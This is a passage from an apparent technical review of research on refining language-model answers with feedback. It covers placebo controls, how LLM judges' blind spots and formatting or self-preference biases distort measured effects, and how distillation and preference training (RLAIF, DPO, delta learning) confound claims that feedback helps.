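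Feedback can also come from a program that can't solve the task itself. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) uses fixed rules both to generate the feedback and to decide whether the final text is acceptable. Every generator receives correct and complete feedback, so differences in the results can't come from the feedback writer. This only works for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and not for the judgments people usually want a stronger model to make.

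### Placebo feedback

Masking the answer doesn't show whether the rest of the comment matters, because any comment makes the prompt longer and suggests that the draft needs work. A *placebo* comment does both without giving useful information. It can be generic advice, such as "make sure you handle all cases", or a real comment written for a different draft. If a strong model's comments work just as well after being shuffled among drafts, neither its diagnoses nor its answers can be responsible for the gain.

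A placebo comment written about another draft can mislead the generator, which makes real feedback look better than it is. Generic advice is less likely to mislead, but it also looks less like real feedback. Neither placebo can show whether real feedback helped by diagnosing the draft's problems or by leaking the answer, because replacing the feedback removes both. An experiment on strong feedback writers therefore needs a check for leaks as well as a placebo.

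Placebos are rare in research on refinement. The clearest examples date from 2026, and they replace test results rather than a stronger model's comments. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used small programming models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 combinations of a model and a problem in which eight earlier attempts had failed. Each model made four more attempts under five conditions:

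| What the model received besides the problem | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

Adding test results to the failed program solved 18 more cases. Generic advice with the same number of bullet points solved only 3 more, so the content of the feedback seems to account for the other 15. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but it reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases.

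The first row changes the practical conclusion, because starting again with no feedback worked as well as showing the models both the failed program and the test results. The feedback was useful, but mainly because it made up for the harm of showing the models their failed programs. An experiment with only a placebo would not have revealed this, and one with only fresh attempts would have made the test results look useless.

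In a later experiment, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) found no advantage for real content. Prompts with information about error patterns solved 10 of 40 hard cases, and placebo prompts solved 12. Real content also gave no advantage when İşcan trained small add-ons to the models. Models with add-ons trained on correctly matched errors solved 8 cases, the same as the untrained models, and those with add-ons trained on shuffled errors solved 10. With so few cases, these results can't show that content is useless. The counts also rely only on visible tests, without the hidden tests used in the earlier experiment.

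*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used shuffled feedback on a larger scale. Two models spent three rounds writing test inputs meant to expose faulty programs. After each round, the real feedback listed which faulty programs each input had caught. The shuffled feedback, used as a placebo, had the same layout and similar numbers of catches but assigned the catches to inputs at random.

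On 114 problems, real feedback raised the share of other faulty programs caught by 0.13 points for one model and lowered it by 0.50 points for the other, compared with the placebo. On 138 further problems, it raised the share by 1.99 and 0.28 points, respectively. The 1.99-point gain was just distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.08 to 3.88), but it disappeared when Liang and colleagues compared equal numbers of usable inputs. Switching from independent attempts to the three-round prompt had a much larger effect, and almost all of that effect also appeared with the placebo.

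## How the choice of judge changes the measured effect of feedback

In the placebo experiments, programs tested whether the models had succeeded. Most chat requests have no such test, so researchers ask a model to judge the answers, and the result can depend on what that judge knows. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use this to explain why Liu and colleagues found a tie between revisions and answers written from scratch. They argue that feedback helps but judges fail to notice the improvement.

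### Two ways of judging the same revisions

To be sure what was wrong with each draft, Don-Yehiya and colleagues damaged good answers on purpose. They took 500 hard requests, mainly about programming, maths and logic, with answers by o3. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, and changed as little as possible. It did this by:

- reversing a cause and its effect
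- leaving out a crucial detail
- swapping a name, number or software library for a related but wrong one
- flipping a logical condition, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is *not* an administrator

It also wrote the three levels of comments, of which the main experiment used the one that gave the fix. Annotators checked 64 of the faulty versions and found 92.2% of them clearly wrong. (The experiment also covered creative writing, but only 59.4% of a sample of 32 damaged stories and poems were clearly wrong, so the main results leave that category out.)

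Another 1,000 drafts came from real conversations in which a user had complained. A model filtered out the complaints it classified as personal. An annotator checked 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them.

A large generator (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised every draft with and without feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the revisions in two ways. To measure the resolution rate, it received the conversation, the draft, the feedback and one revision, and decided whether the revision had dealt with the feedback. To measure preference, it received the conversation and both revisions in random order, but not the feedback, and chose the better revision or declared a tie.

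The two measures disagree:

| Drafts and generator | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred no-feedback version | Judge preferred feedback version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Planted errors, small | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% | 14.5% |
| Real complaints, large | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 12.1% |
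| Real complaints, small | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% | 13.2% |

Feedback raised the resolution rate in every row, but the judge preferred the no-feedback version in three of the four. On planted errors, the judge's preferences form a crossover, in which feedback appears to help the small model and harm the large one. The resolution rates show no crossover, so a crossover in preferences can come from the judge rather than the generators.

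### When only one version fixed the fault

Preferring the version written without feedback isn't always a mistake. The large model usually fixed the planted error either way, and the version written without feedback may have been better in other respects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the cases where only the feedback version had fixed the fault:

| Drafts and generator | Cases | Judge chose the fixed version | Judge chose the faulty version | Tie |
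|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors, small | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints, large | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints, small | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

(The small model's resolution rates imply at least 632 such cases among 2,000 planted errors, so the 574 probably leave some out.)

These mistakes are numerous enough to matter. Combining the two tables gives an estimate of what the overall preferences would have been if the judge had chosen the fixed version in all of these cases and kept its other verdicts:

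| Drafts and generator | Actual preference, with feedback to without | Preference after correcting these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large | 27.2% to 37.8% | 31.9% to 33.8% |
| Real complaints, large | 32.5% to 55.4% | 46.7% to 41.9% |
| Real complaints, small | 35.0% to 51.8% | 47.6% to 40.7% |

On real complaints, the correction turns a clear loss for feedback into a modest win. On planted errors, it only brings the large model's result close to a tie. Both of the large model's versions had fixed the fault in about 85% of those cases, so a preference test there mostly compares other differences between the answers. Even a perfect judge might find no overall preference for feedback that fixes an extra 9% of answers.

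In the large model's results on real complaints, the judge chose the feedback version in 34.0% of the cases where only that version had dealt with the complaint, and in about 32% of the others. Dealing with the complaint seems to have made almost no difference to the judge's choice. On planted errors, the figures are 54.6% and 24%, so fixing the error made a large difference. Either the judge gave little weight to what real users complained about, or the labels for which version dealt with the complaint are often wrong.

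### How far to trust the resolution rate

There is some evidence for the second explanation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the automatic resolution verdicts with human ones and calculated *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is how often the model and the people agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.81 on 94 revisions of planted errors but only 0.24 on 63 revisions from real conversations. If the model and the people each counted 60% of revisions as successful, they would agree 52% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.81 would then mean 91% agreement, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean about 64%.

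A judge's mistakes can either shrink or inflate the measured effect of feedback. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on both revisions, the measured difference between them shrinks, and the true effect is larger than 19 or 27 points. But the resolution judge reads the feedback, and only one of the two revisions was written by a model that had also read it. If a user asks for "more about costs", a revision that adds a paragraph headed "Costs" will look responsive even if the paragraph is useless, and mistakes of this sort would inflate the effect.

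The experiment with vaguer comments helps here. Whatever comment the generator received, the resolution judge always received the one that gave the fix:

| Comment to the generator | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only says the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

When the feedback is only "Nope", the generator has no wording to echo, yet the small model's rate of fixing errors was still 10.3 points higher than without feedback. So about a third of its full gain can't come from repeating the comment back to the judge. The large model's 3.4-point gain is less certain because the vaguer comments were tested on only 400 drafts. An appendix gives lower rates for the large model at the two vaguer levels, but it also uses a lower baseline, and the resulting gains are 3.2 and 9.2 points.

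A judge that reads the feedback also depends on the feedback being right. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked structured physics questions more accurately when they received a correct solution and less accurately when they received a false one. Feedback on the planted errors avoids this problem because the model that wrote each comment had planted the error itself. But a real user may insist on something false, and a judge that judges by the complaint would then reward a revision that made the answer wrong.

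A high resolution rate also does not prove that refinement left the rest of the answer intact. The judge was instructed to look for new errors, but the annotators reported that they could not rule out such errors themselves because the answers were long and covered a wide range of subjects.

### Why a good judge misses an error

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed well as a judge in other comparisons. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 350 pairs of answers in which one answer was objectively right. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the correct label most often, 96.4% of the time. It could also recognise the planted errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had it compare each original answer with its damaged version, it preferred the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. Even if all its mistakes had fallen among the 205 difficult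 cases, it would still have preferred the original in more than three-quarters of them, yet it chose the fixed revision in only 54.6% of them.

An original and its damaged copy are almost identical, so the error stands out, but two revisions of the same draft differ in many places. The judge has to notice the one line that deletes every user's account when the headings, the explanation and the order of the steps have also changed.

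Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model has trouble judging problems it couldn't fix by itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model in which only the version made with feedback had fixed the error. They then divided the pairs by whether Gemini 3 Flash had needed feedback to fix the error when it revised the same drafts. It chose the correct version 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the error both with and without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback.

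Using the small model's revisions was a good choice because Gemini 3 Flash's own revisions would have included no faulty version to reject in the cases it could fix unaided. The sizes of the two groups are not given, but if the two models' failures were unrelated, the harder group would have about 59 pairs. Its rate would then have a standard error of about 6 points, and the 15.5-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

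The gap may come from the judge's own inability, but it could also arise because some errors are subtle enough that any model would find them harder to fix and to notice. The results with other judges fit either explanation. On the small model's cases, Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions correctly 67.6% of the time, against 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the large model's cases, Gemini 3 Flash was correct 54.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.6%. A more capable judge helped with the weak generator's errors but not with the strong generator's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is because Gemini 3.1 Pro is not far enough ahead of Gemini 3 Flash.

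A third generator, GPT-OSS-20B, revised about 400 drafts. It fixed 48.5% of errors without feedback and 54.7% with it. When only the feedback version fixed the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that version 95.2% of the time. Such cases must have been few, but the result counts against the idea that judges are biased against feedback in general. The problem seems to arise when the generator is nearly as good as the judge. The judge is most likely to miss the errors that such a generator can't fix without help, so preference tests will tend to underestimate the effect of feedback more as generators improve.

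A judge from another developer might have different blind spots. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may give high marks to text containing errors that its model family tends to overlook. But changing the family may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of judging model tended to make the same mistakes, even with each vendor's more capable models.

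### A preference for polish

Missing the error might make the judge indifferent between the two versions, but it doesn't explain why the judge would prefer the faulty one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that revising without feedback adds more general polish, and that the judge favors it. They had a model classify each of the large model's revisions by whether it mainly improved content (facts, completeness or logic), mainly improved style (tone, concision or formatting), or made no improvement. With feedback, more of the revisions mainly improved content and fewer made no improvement.

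That result is partly due to how they selected the cases. They classified only those where the feedback version had fixed an error and the other version had not, and all the planted errors were errors of content. To show that feedback generally moves revision away from style, they would have to classify all 2,000 drafts.

A two-stage experiment gives better evidence. It started from the large model's no-feedback revisions that still contained the planted error, so the text already had one round of polish. Gemini 3 Flash revised these again, either with the feedback or without it:

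| Comparison | Preferred second revision with feedback | Preferred the alternative | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first revision | 51.0% | 37.6% | 11.8% |
| Against a second revision without feedback | 28.9% | 57.3% | 13.7% |

Feedback appears to help in the first row, but the result reverses in the second, where both versions had the same number of revisions. In 123 cases, only the version with feedback had fixed the error, but the judge chose it in just 34.2% of them. Both versions started from the same polished text, so the fixed version can't have lost because it missed the first round of polish. Another round of unguided revision apparently added something the judge favored over a correct answer.

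No people made the pairwise judgments, so it is unknown whether that something was worth having. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried human judging on a small scale and found it too difficult, because the answers were long and the annotators would have needed expertise in many fields. They instead assume that an answer without the planted error is better than one that still has it. This is reasonable when the error is a command that deletes every account, but less certain when it is a small slip in a long answer. For real complaints, the assumption also relies on the weak resolution labels.

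### What the first request leaves out

A judge and a user can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose one in ten people who ask for a pasta recipe want a vegan one, and half of the others would be happy with a vegan recipe. A recipe with cream suits 90% of the people who might have sent the request, and a vegan recipe suits 55%. A judge that knows only the request should choose the recipe with cream, but once this user has asked for a vegan recipe, it should choose the vegan one.

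In symbols, let u(r, w) be how well a response r serves someone who wants w. A judge that receives only the request x can at best estimate

E[ u(r, w) | x ]

which is an average over everything that people who send this request might want. The user's follow-up f narrows down what this particular person wants, and the value of the response to them is

E[ u(r, w) | x, f ]

Feedback that adds a requirement can raise a response's score from a judge that knows about the requirement and lower its score from a judge that doesn't. The second judge will then record a larger loss the more closely the generator followed the feedback.

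This argument doesn't apply to planted errors. Everyone who asks how to delete inactive accounts wants to keep the active ones, so the request is enough for the judge to prefer the right command. Showing the judge the complaint would still help, but only by making the error easier to find.

Giving a judge the relevant information can help more than using a better judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that receive only a system's output with judges that also receive the facts needed to check it. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty outputs a judge flags and the share of sound outputs it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, the best judge without the facts scored 0.587 and the worst judge with them scored 0.775. A user's complaint is less reliable than checked facts, so showing it to a judge would probably help less.

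### Does this answer the earlier study?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues say their results explain why Liu and colleagues found no advantage for revisions. This explanation fits the earlier experiment's results when the reward model received only the request, where the revisions lost heavily. It fits less well when the reward model also received the complaint. The revisions then did far better, but they only drew level on one log and lost slightly on the other, even though the complaint identified what needed fixing, such as a missing label on the vertical axis.

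The reward model may still have been at fault. It was older and probably much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it received the complaint without the draft. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test that reward model or show the complaint to their pairwise judge, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the preference for no-feedback versions would disappear if the judge knew what the user had complained about.

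The two studies also have different controls. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe their no-feedback condition as similar to the earlier one, but their generator revised the faulty draft, while GPT-4o-mini started again without it and so couldn't inherit its errors. If Gemini 3 Flash had answered the 500 requests from scratch, it wouldn't have seen the planted errors and might have avoided them as often as it fixed them with feedback. So it can be true both that feedback clearly helps a model revise a draft and that a strong model does just as well by starting again.

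The two studies also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that a model classified as personal, whereas the earlier study kept them, along with many messages that were not complaints. Cleaner feedback, rather than the change of judge, could explain some of the better results. The reply shows that a judge could have hidden a real benefit in the earlier study, but it does not show that this happened.

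### Judges can also inflate the generator effect

When one model writes both revisions, they tend to be similar in style. If the model often uses headings and bullet points, both revisions will probably have them, so a judge's preference for bullet points won't favour either one. A new model's answer and an old chatbot's draft have less in common. If the new model more often uses a feature that the judge prefers, the effect of that preference will count as part of the generator effect, even if the feature doesn't help the user.

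Formatting can have a very large influence. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose markdown minus the share on which it chose prose:

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
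|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

With ties split evenly, a score of +0.76 means that answers containing nothing extra win 88% of the time. People might also find markdown easier to read, so Soumik had two annotators judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs.

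The evidence on length is more mixed. The last column of the table comes from pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, and two of the five judges slightly preferred the shorter one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the generators rewrote their summaries to nearly equal length, the longer one still won 57%. Longer summaries may contain more of the article, so some of their wins in the original comparisons could have been deserved.

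Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which tested fifteen judges on answers of known quality, may explain why other results differ. The judges penalised obvious padding, but some favoured answers that seemed to have more substance, and the most capable judges were close to neutral. Length may therefore matter mainly when the extra text looks useful.

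For Gemini 3.1 Pro the correlation was 0.0007, so length is unlikely to explain its preferences in the planted-error experiment. Formatting is a more likely explanation, since an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, favored markdown the most of the five models Soumik tested.

### Judges and their own model family

The judge in a comparison is often a strong model that wrote one of the answers, or a close relative of the model that did. It may favour that answer because the answer is better or because it is familiar. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question with the authorship hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other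 seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.68.

Hiding the models' names does not prevent the bias, which appeared even when the names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed them, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Answers by either model from a judge's own family gained 1.27 places on average, although that figure includes the judge's own answers. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the others were wrong, but this seems unlikely to explain the bias in all eight judges.

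Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for the same bias among relatives, using judges that never saw their own answers. Their analysis also shows how easily the strength of a generator passes for bias in a judge. They write the average support that a judge from family j gives to answers from family c as

P(j, c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is how good family c's answers are and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular pairing, an interaction like the one between feedback and generator. The obvious way to measure bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. With four families, this comes to

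(4/3) × (b_f + γ_ff)

so a family that writes good answers will seem to have a biased judge. Comparing how different judges treat the *same* family's answers removes b_f and leaves (4/3) × γ_ff. By the first method, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16.0 points and the Yi judge not at all. By the second, both favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, enough to turn an even contest between two generators into an apparent generator effect.

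Asking a narrower question reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges decided whether answers met single criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a given software test. This resembles a resolution check more than a preference test. Judges were still more likely to pass a failed answer if it was their own. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the software tests, but it wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The bias was much weaker than in pairwise comparisons, and a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced it further.

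In the planted-error experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged revisions by Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B. A preference for its own model family could explain part of the 37-point gap between the two generators without feedback, if the judge passed some failures by Gemini 3 Flash that it would have caught in Qwen3-8B's revisions. The judge's close agreement with human annotators on planted errors suggests that this part is small. It could be larger on real complaints, where the gap was 44 points and the agreement was weak. The same preference can't explain why the judge favoured one of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions over another.

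## Training on refined responses from a stronger teacher

A developer can fine-tune a small model on old requests paired with answers that were revised after users complained. If a stronger model wrote the revised answers, this is also distillation. The small model can improve by learning from the stronger one, so its improvement doesn't show that the complaints helped.

The small model also trains on the request and the revised answer without the complaint that led to the revision. This works well for the sales chart, because nearly everyone wants a labelled axis. But if the complaint was that a pasta recipe should be vegan, the small model learns to answer a plain request for a pasta recipe with a vegan one.

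### Fine-tuning with and without feedback

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on answers written by GPT-4o-mini. Each training set had 20,000 conversations from either LMSYS or WildChat. In the first kind of set, GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen requests from scratch. In the second, it answered requests that had led to complaints, also from scratch. In the third, it used the complaints to revise the old answers. The researchers trained each model five times on each set and averaged the results.

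GPT-4 then scored the trained models on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions written by people. WildBench has requests from real users that are harder and, on average, more than five times as long. Liu and colleagues used 500 of them. WildBench scores can be negative.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
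| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complained-about requests, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complained-about requests, with feedback | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, complained-about requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
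| WildChat, complained-about requests, with feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on revised WildChat answers raised Mistral's WildBench score by 50.8 points, which looks like a great success for feedback. The other rows divide this gain into three parts:

50.8 = 75.2 (learning from GPT-4o-mini) − 4.5 (using complained-about requests) − 19.9 (adding the draft and feedback)

So the teacher explains more than the whole gain, and Mistral would have done better if trained on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote without the complaints. On WildBench, training on revisions gave worse results than training on from-scratch answers to the same requests in all four comparisons. The smallest gap is about four standard errors, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain it.

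The result on MT-Bench is the opposite. Revisions beat from-scratch answers in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. For Vicuna with WildChat data, the draft and feedback account for 0.48 of the 0.77 total gain. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and repeating the training five times doesn't show how much the result depends on them.

The paper's text says that, with from-scratch answers, requests that drew complaints led to better MT-Bench scores than random ones in three of four settings. Its table shows this in only two of four, since Vicuna's scores rose with both logs and Mistral's fell with both. Three of four is the correct count for the comparison of revisions with from-scratch answers.

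The paper also reports that every MT-Bench difference from the random-request set is statistically significant, and presents this as confirmation that feedback helps. But Mistral with LMSYS data scored significantly lower with feedback (5.86) than with random requests (6.02). The significance tests also don't directly compare revisions with from-scratch answers to the same requests, which would hold the requests fixed.

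Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained on revisions do badly on WildBench because its requests are already clear. A model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow a clear request less closely. This fits their comparison of the answers themselves, where revisions lost heavily, especially on WildChat, when the reward model was given only the request. A model in training is also given only the request, and Mistral lost 19.9 points with WildChat data, compared with 7.5 with LMSYS data.

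The old drafts could also be responsible. No training set contained drafts that GPT-4o-mini had revised without the complaints, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by the drafts from the harm done by the feedback. The judge is a less likely explanation, because in a check on Vicuna with WildChat data, WildBench's own judge also ranked the revisions last, with a score of 0.1 against 4.8 for from-scratch answers to the same requests.

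Another condition used no new answers. It used a training method called KTO to make responses that users had praised more likely and responses they had complained about less likely. With WildChat data, this raised Mistral's WildBench score from −19.0 to 11.7, but with LMSYS data the score hardly changed. This difference may be due to the models that wrote the praised responses rather than the quality of the users' feedback. GPT models wrote the praised responses in WildChat, while Vicuna-13B and similar models probably wrote most of those in LMSYS. KTO may therefore have improved Mistral by making it imitate GPT, in which case even this condition includes distillation.

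### Preferences from a stronger judge

The same confusion had already affected research on training with preferences. Around 2023, developers of open chatbots commonly began by fine-tuning a model on answers by GPT-3.5. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and trained the model to make the preferred ones more likely. This second stage, called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, often improved the models a great deal, but it also used a stronger model than the first stage did.

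In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if GPT-4 simply wrote the answers. They took about 46,000 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The two-stage recipe used 10% of the requests for fine-tuning and the rest for preference pairs, each with one answer by the teacher and one by the model in training. The simpler method used the teacher's answers to all the requests for fine-tuning. The researchers measured win rates against an older GPT-3 model on 805 other requests.

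When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, training on GPT-4's preferences raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without any preferences, worked as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 was both the teacher and the judge, the preference stage added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues found similar results using Claude instead of GPT-4. The test should have favoured preference training, because the same judge, with the same instructions, both chose the preferred training answers and scored the final models.

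Llama 7B was an exception, since it had gained little from preferences even with the weaker teacher. Its own answers might have made poor training material, so Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and the stronger Mistral 7B:

| Model in training | Pairs with Llama's answers | Pairs with Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

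Changing the data shifted the win rate by 2.6 points for both models, which could be chance. Changing the model shifted it by 23.5 points with either set of data. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the base model than on whose answers it trains on. But these are final win rates, and Mistral may already have been well ahead before the preference stage. Showing that Mistral learns more from preferences would require subtracting each model's score from before that stage.

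Sharma and colleagues also give a simplified example to explain how imitation can beat preferences. A model chooses among 100 possible responses, ranked by quality. The teacher usually picks responses around the 80th percentile and the weaker model picks responses around the 40th. Imitating the teacher moves the weaker model straight to the better responses. Preference training instead compares responses that the weaker model already writes, and estimates a reward r(a) for each response a. The new probability of a response is

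π(a) ∝ πₛ(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

where πₛ(a) is its old probability and β, set to 0.1 here, controls how far the model can move. Because the formula multiplies old probabilities, a very rare response can stay rare even if it is excellent. Suppose the weaker model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a response whose reward is 1 higher than all the others. Training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to only about 2%.

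This example doesn't fully explain the experiments. Every preference pair in them included an answer by the teacher, so the pairs contained strong answers when GPT-4 was the teacher, but preferences still added almost nothing.

Sharma and colleagues claim only that simply replacing people with AI in this recipe may give worse results for the money. They think AI preferences could work well if the pairs contained good enough answers and the judge labelled them accurately. They also warn against applying the result to human feedback, because people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write an excellent one, while GPT-4 can do both equally easily.

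### Preferences between two weak models

Later work qualifies the advice to fine-tune on a stronger teacher's answers, which only helps if those answers are better than what the model has already learned from. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, fine-tuning an already well-trained model on answers by Qwen3-32B lowered its scores on every task. But training the same model to prefer those answers over answers by the tiny Qwen3-0.6B brought strong gains in maths and coding.

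Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that neither answer in a pair has to come from a strong model. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 57.2 on average across 11 benchmarks, and trained it to prefer answers by a 3-billion-parameter model over answers by a 1.5-billion-parameter one:

| Model or training data | Average score |
|---|---|
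| The 8-billion-parameter model before preference training | 57.2 |
| The model that wrote the preferred answers | 57.5 |
| The model that wrote the rejected answers | 45.8 |
| After training on these pairs | 63.4 |
| After training on pairs from much stronger models, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

In the weak pairs, the larger model's answer always counted as better, even when it was worse, without anyone comparing the two answers. GPT-4o's labels matched this rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on those labels instead gave about the same result, 62.9.

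In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it on the reversed preferences instead lowered the score to 63.2, so the small gain wasn't a general effect of preference training. Fine-tuning it on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7.

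They also give a mathematical explanation for a simple classifier. Treat each model as a direction, and let its quality be the cosine of the angle between that direction and the ideal one. The model in training has quality α₀, and the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers have qualities α₊ and α₋. Preference training moves the model towards the first and away from the second, which changes α₀ in proportion to

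(α₊ − α₋)(1 − α₀²) − α₀n

where n measures how far this movement reinforces the model's existing errors. The first term is positive whenever the preferred answers come from the better model, even if both are worse than the model in training. If the models' errors are unrelated, n will usually be close to zero. That is less certain for language models, which learn from much of the same text and may share errors.

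Training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers that differed in quality didn't always improve it. Of the 21 pairings of Qwen models that Geng and colleagues tried, two made it worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that training discouraged answers that were better than anything the 8-billion-parameter model could write.

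These results revise the picture from 2024 by showing that preference training can bring large gains without a stronger teacher or judge. If a developer pairs each old draft with a stronger model's revision and always prefers the revision, an improvement in the trained model wouldn't show that the feedback contributed anything. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, labels based only on model size raised the average score by 6.2 points.

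### Learning to recognise the author

Always preferring one model's answers has another drawback, which is that the trained model can learn the difference between the authors instead of the difference in quality. The experiments above used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which compares how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer y₊ and the rejected answer y₋:

m = β × ( log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

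Here x is the request, π₀ is the model before this stage and π is the model in training. The loss for each pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), so minimizing it increases m. A pair's influence on further training is proportional to σ(−m), which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.007 when m reaches 5.

Suppose every revised chart comes with a bulleted list and no draft does. Making bulleted lists more likely would raise m on every pair, including those where the complaint was about the axis. Once m is large, the pairs barely affect training, and the model may have learned little about axes.

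Geng and colleagues show that preference training can greatly amplify a superficial difference between responses. Llama 3.2 3B normally writes about six bold headings in a response. After they trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it wrote 81 on average, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, it wrote about one.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in safety training. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for 10,000 safety-related requests. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. In another, the model being trained wrote both, and a reward model picked the better and the worse. They then gave the trained models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers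 were.

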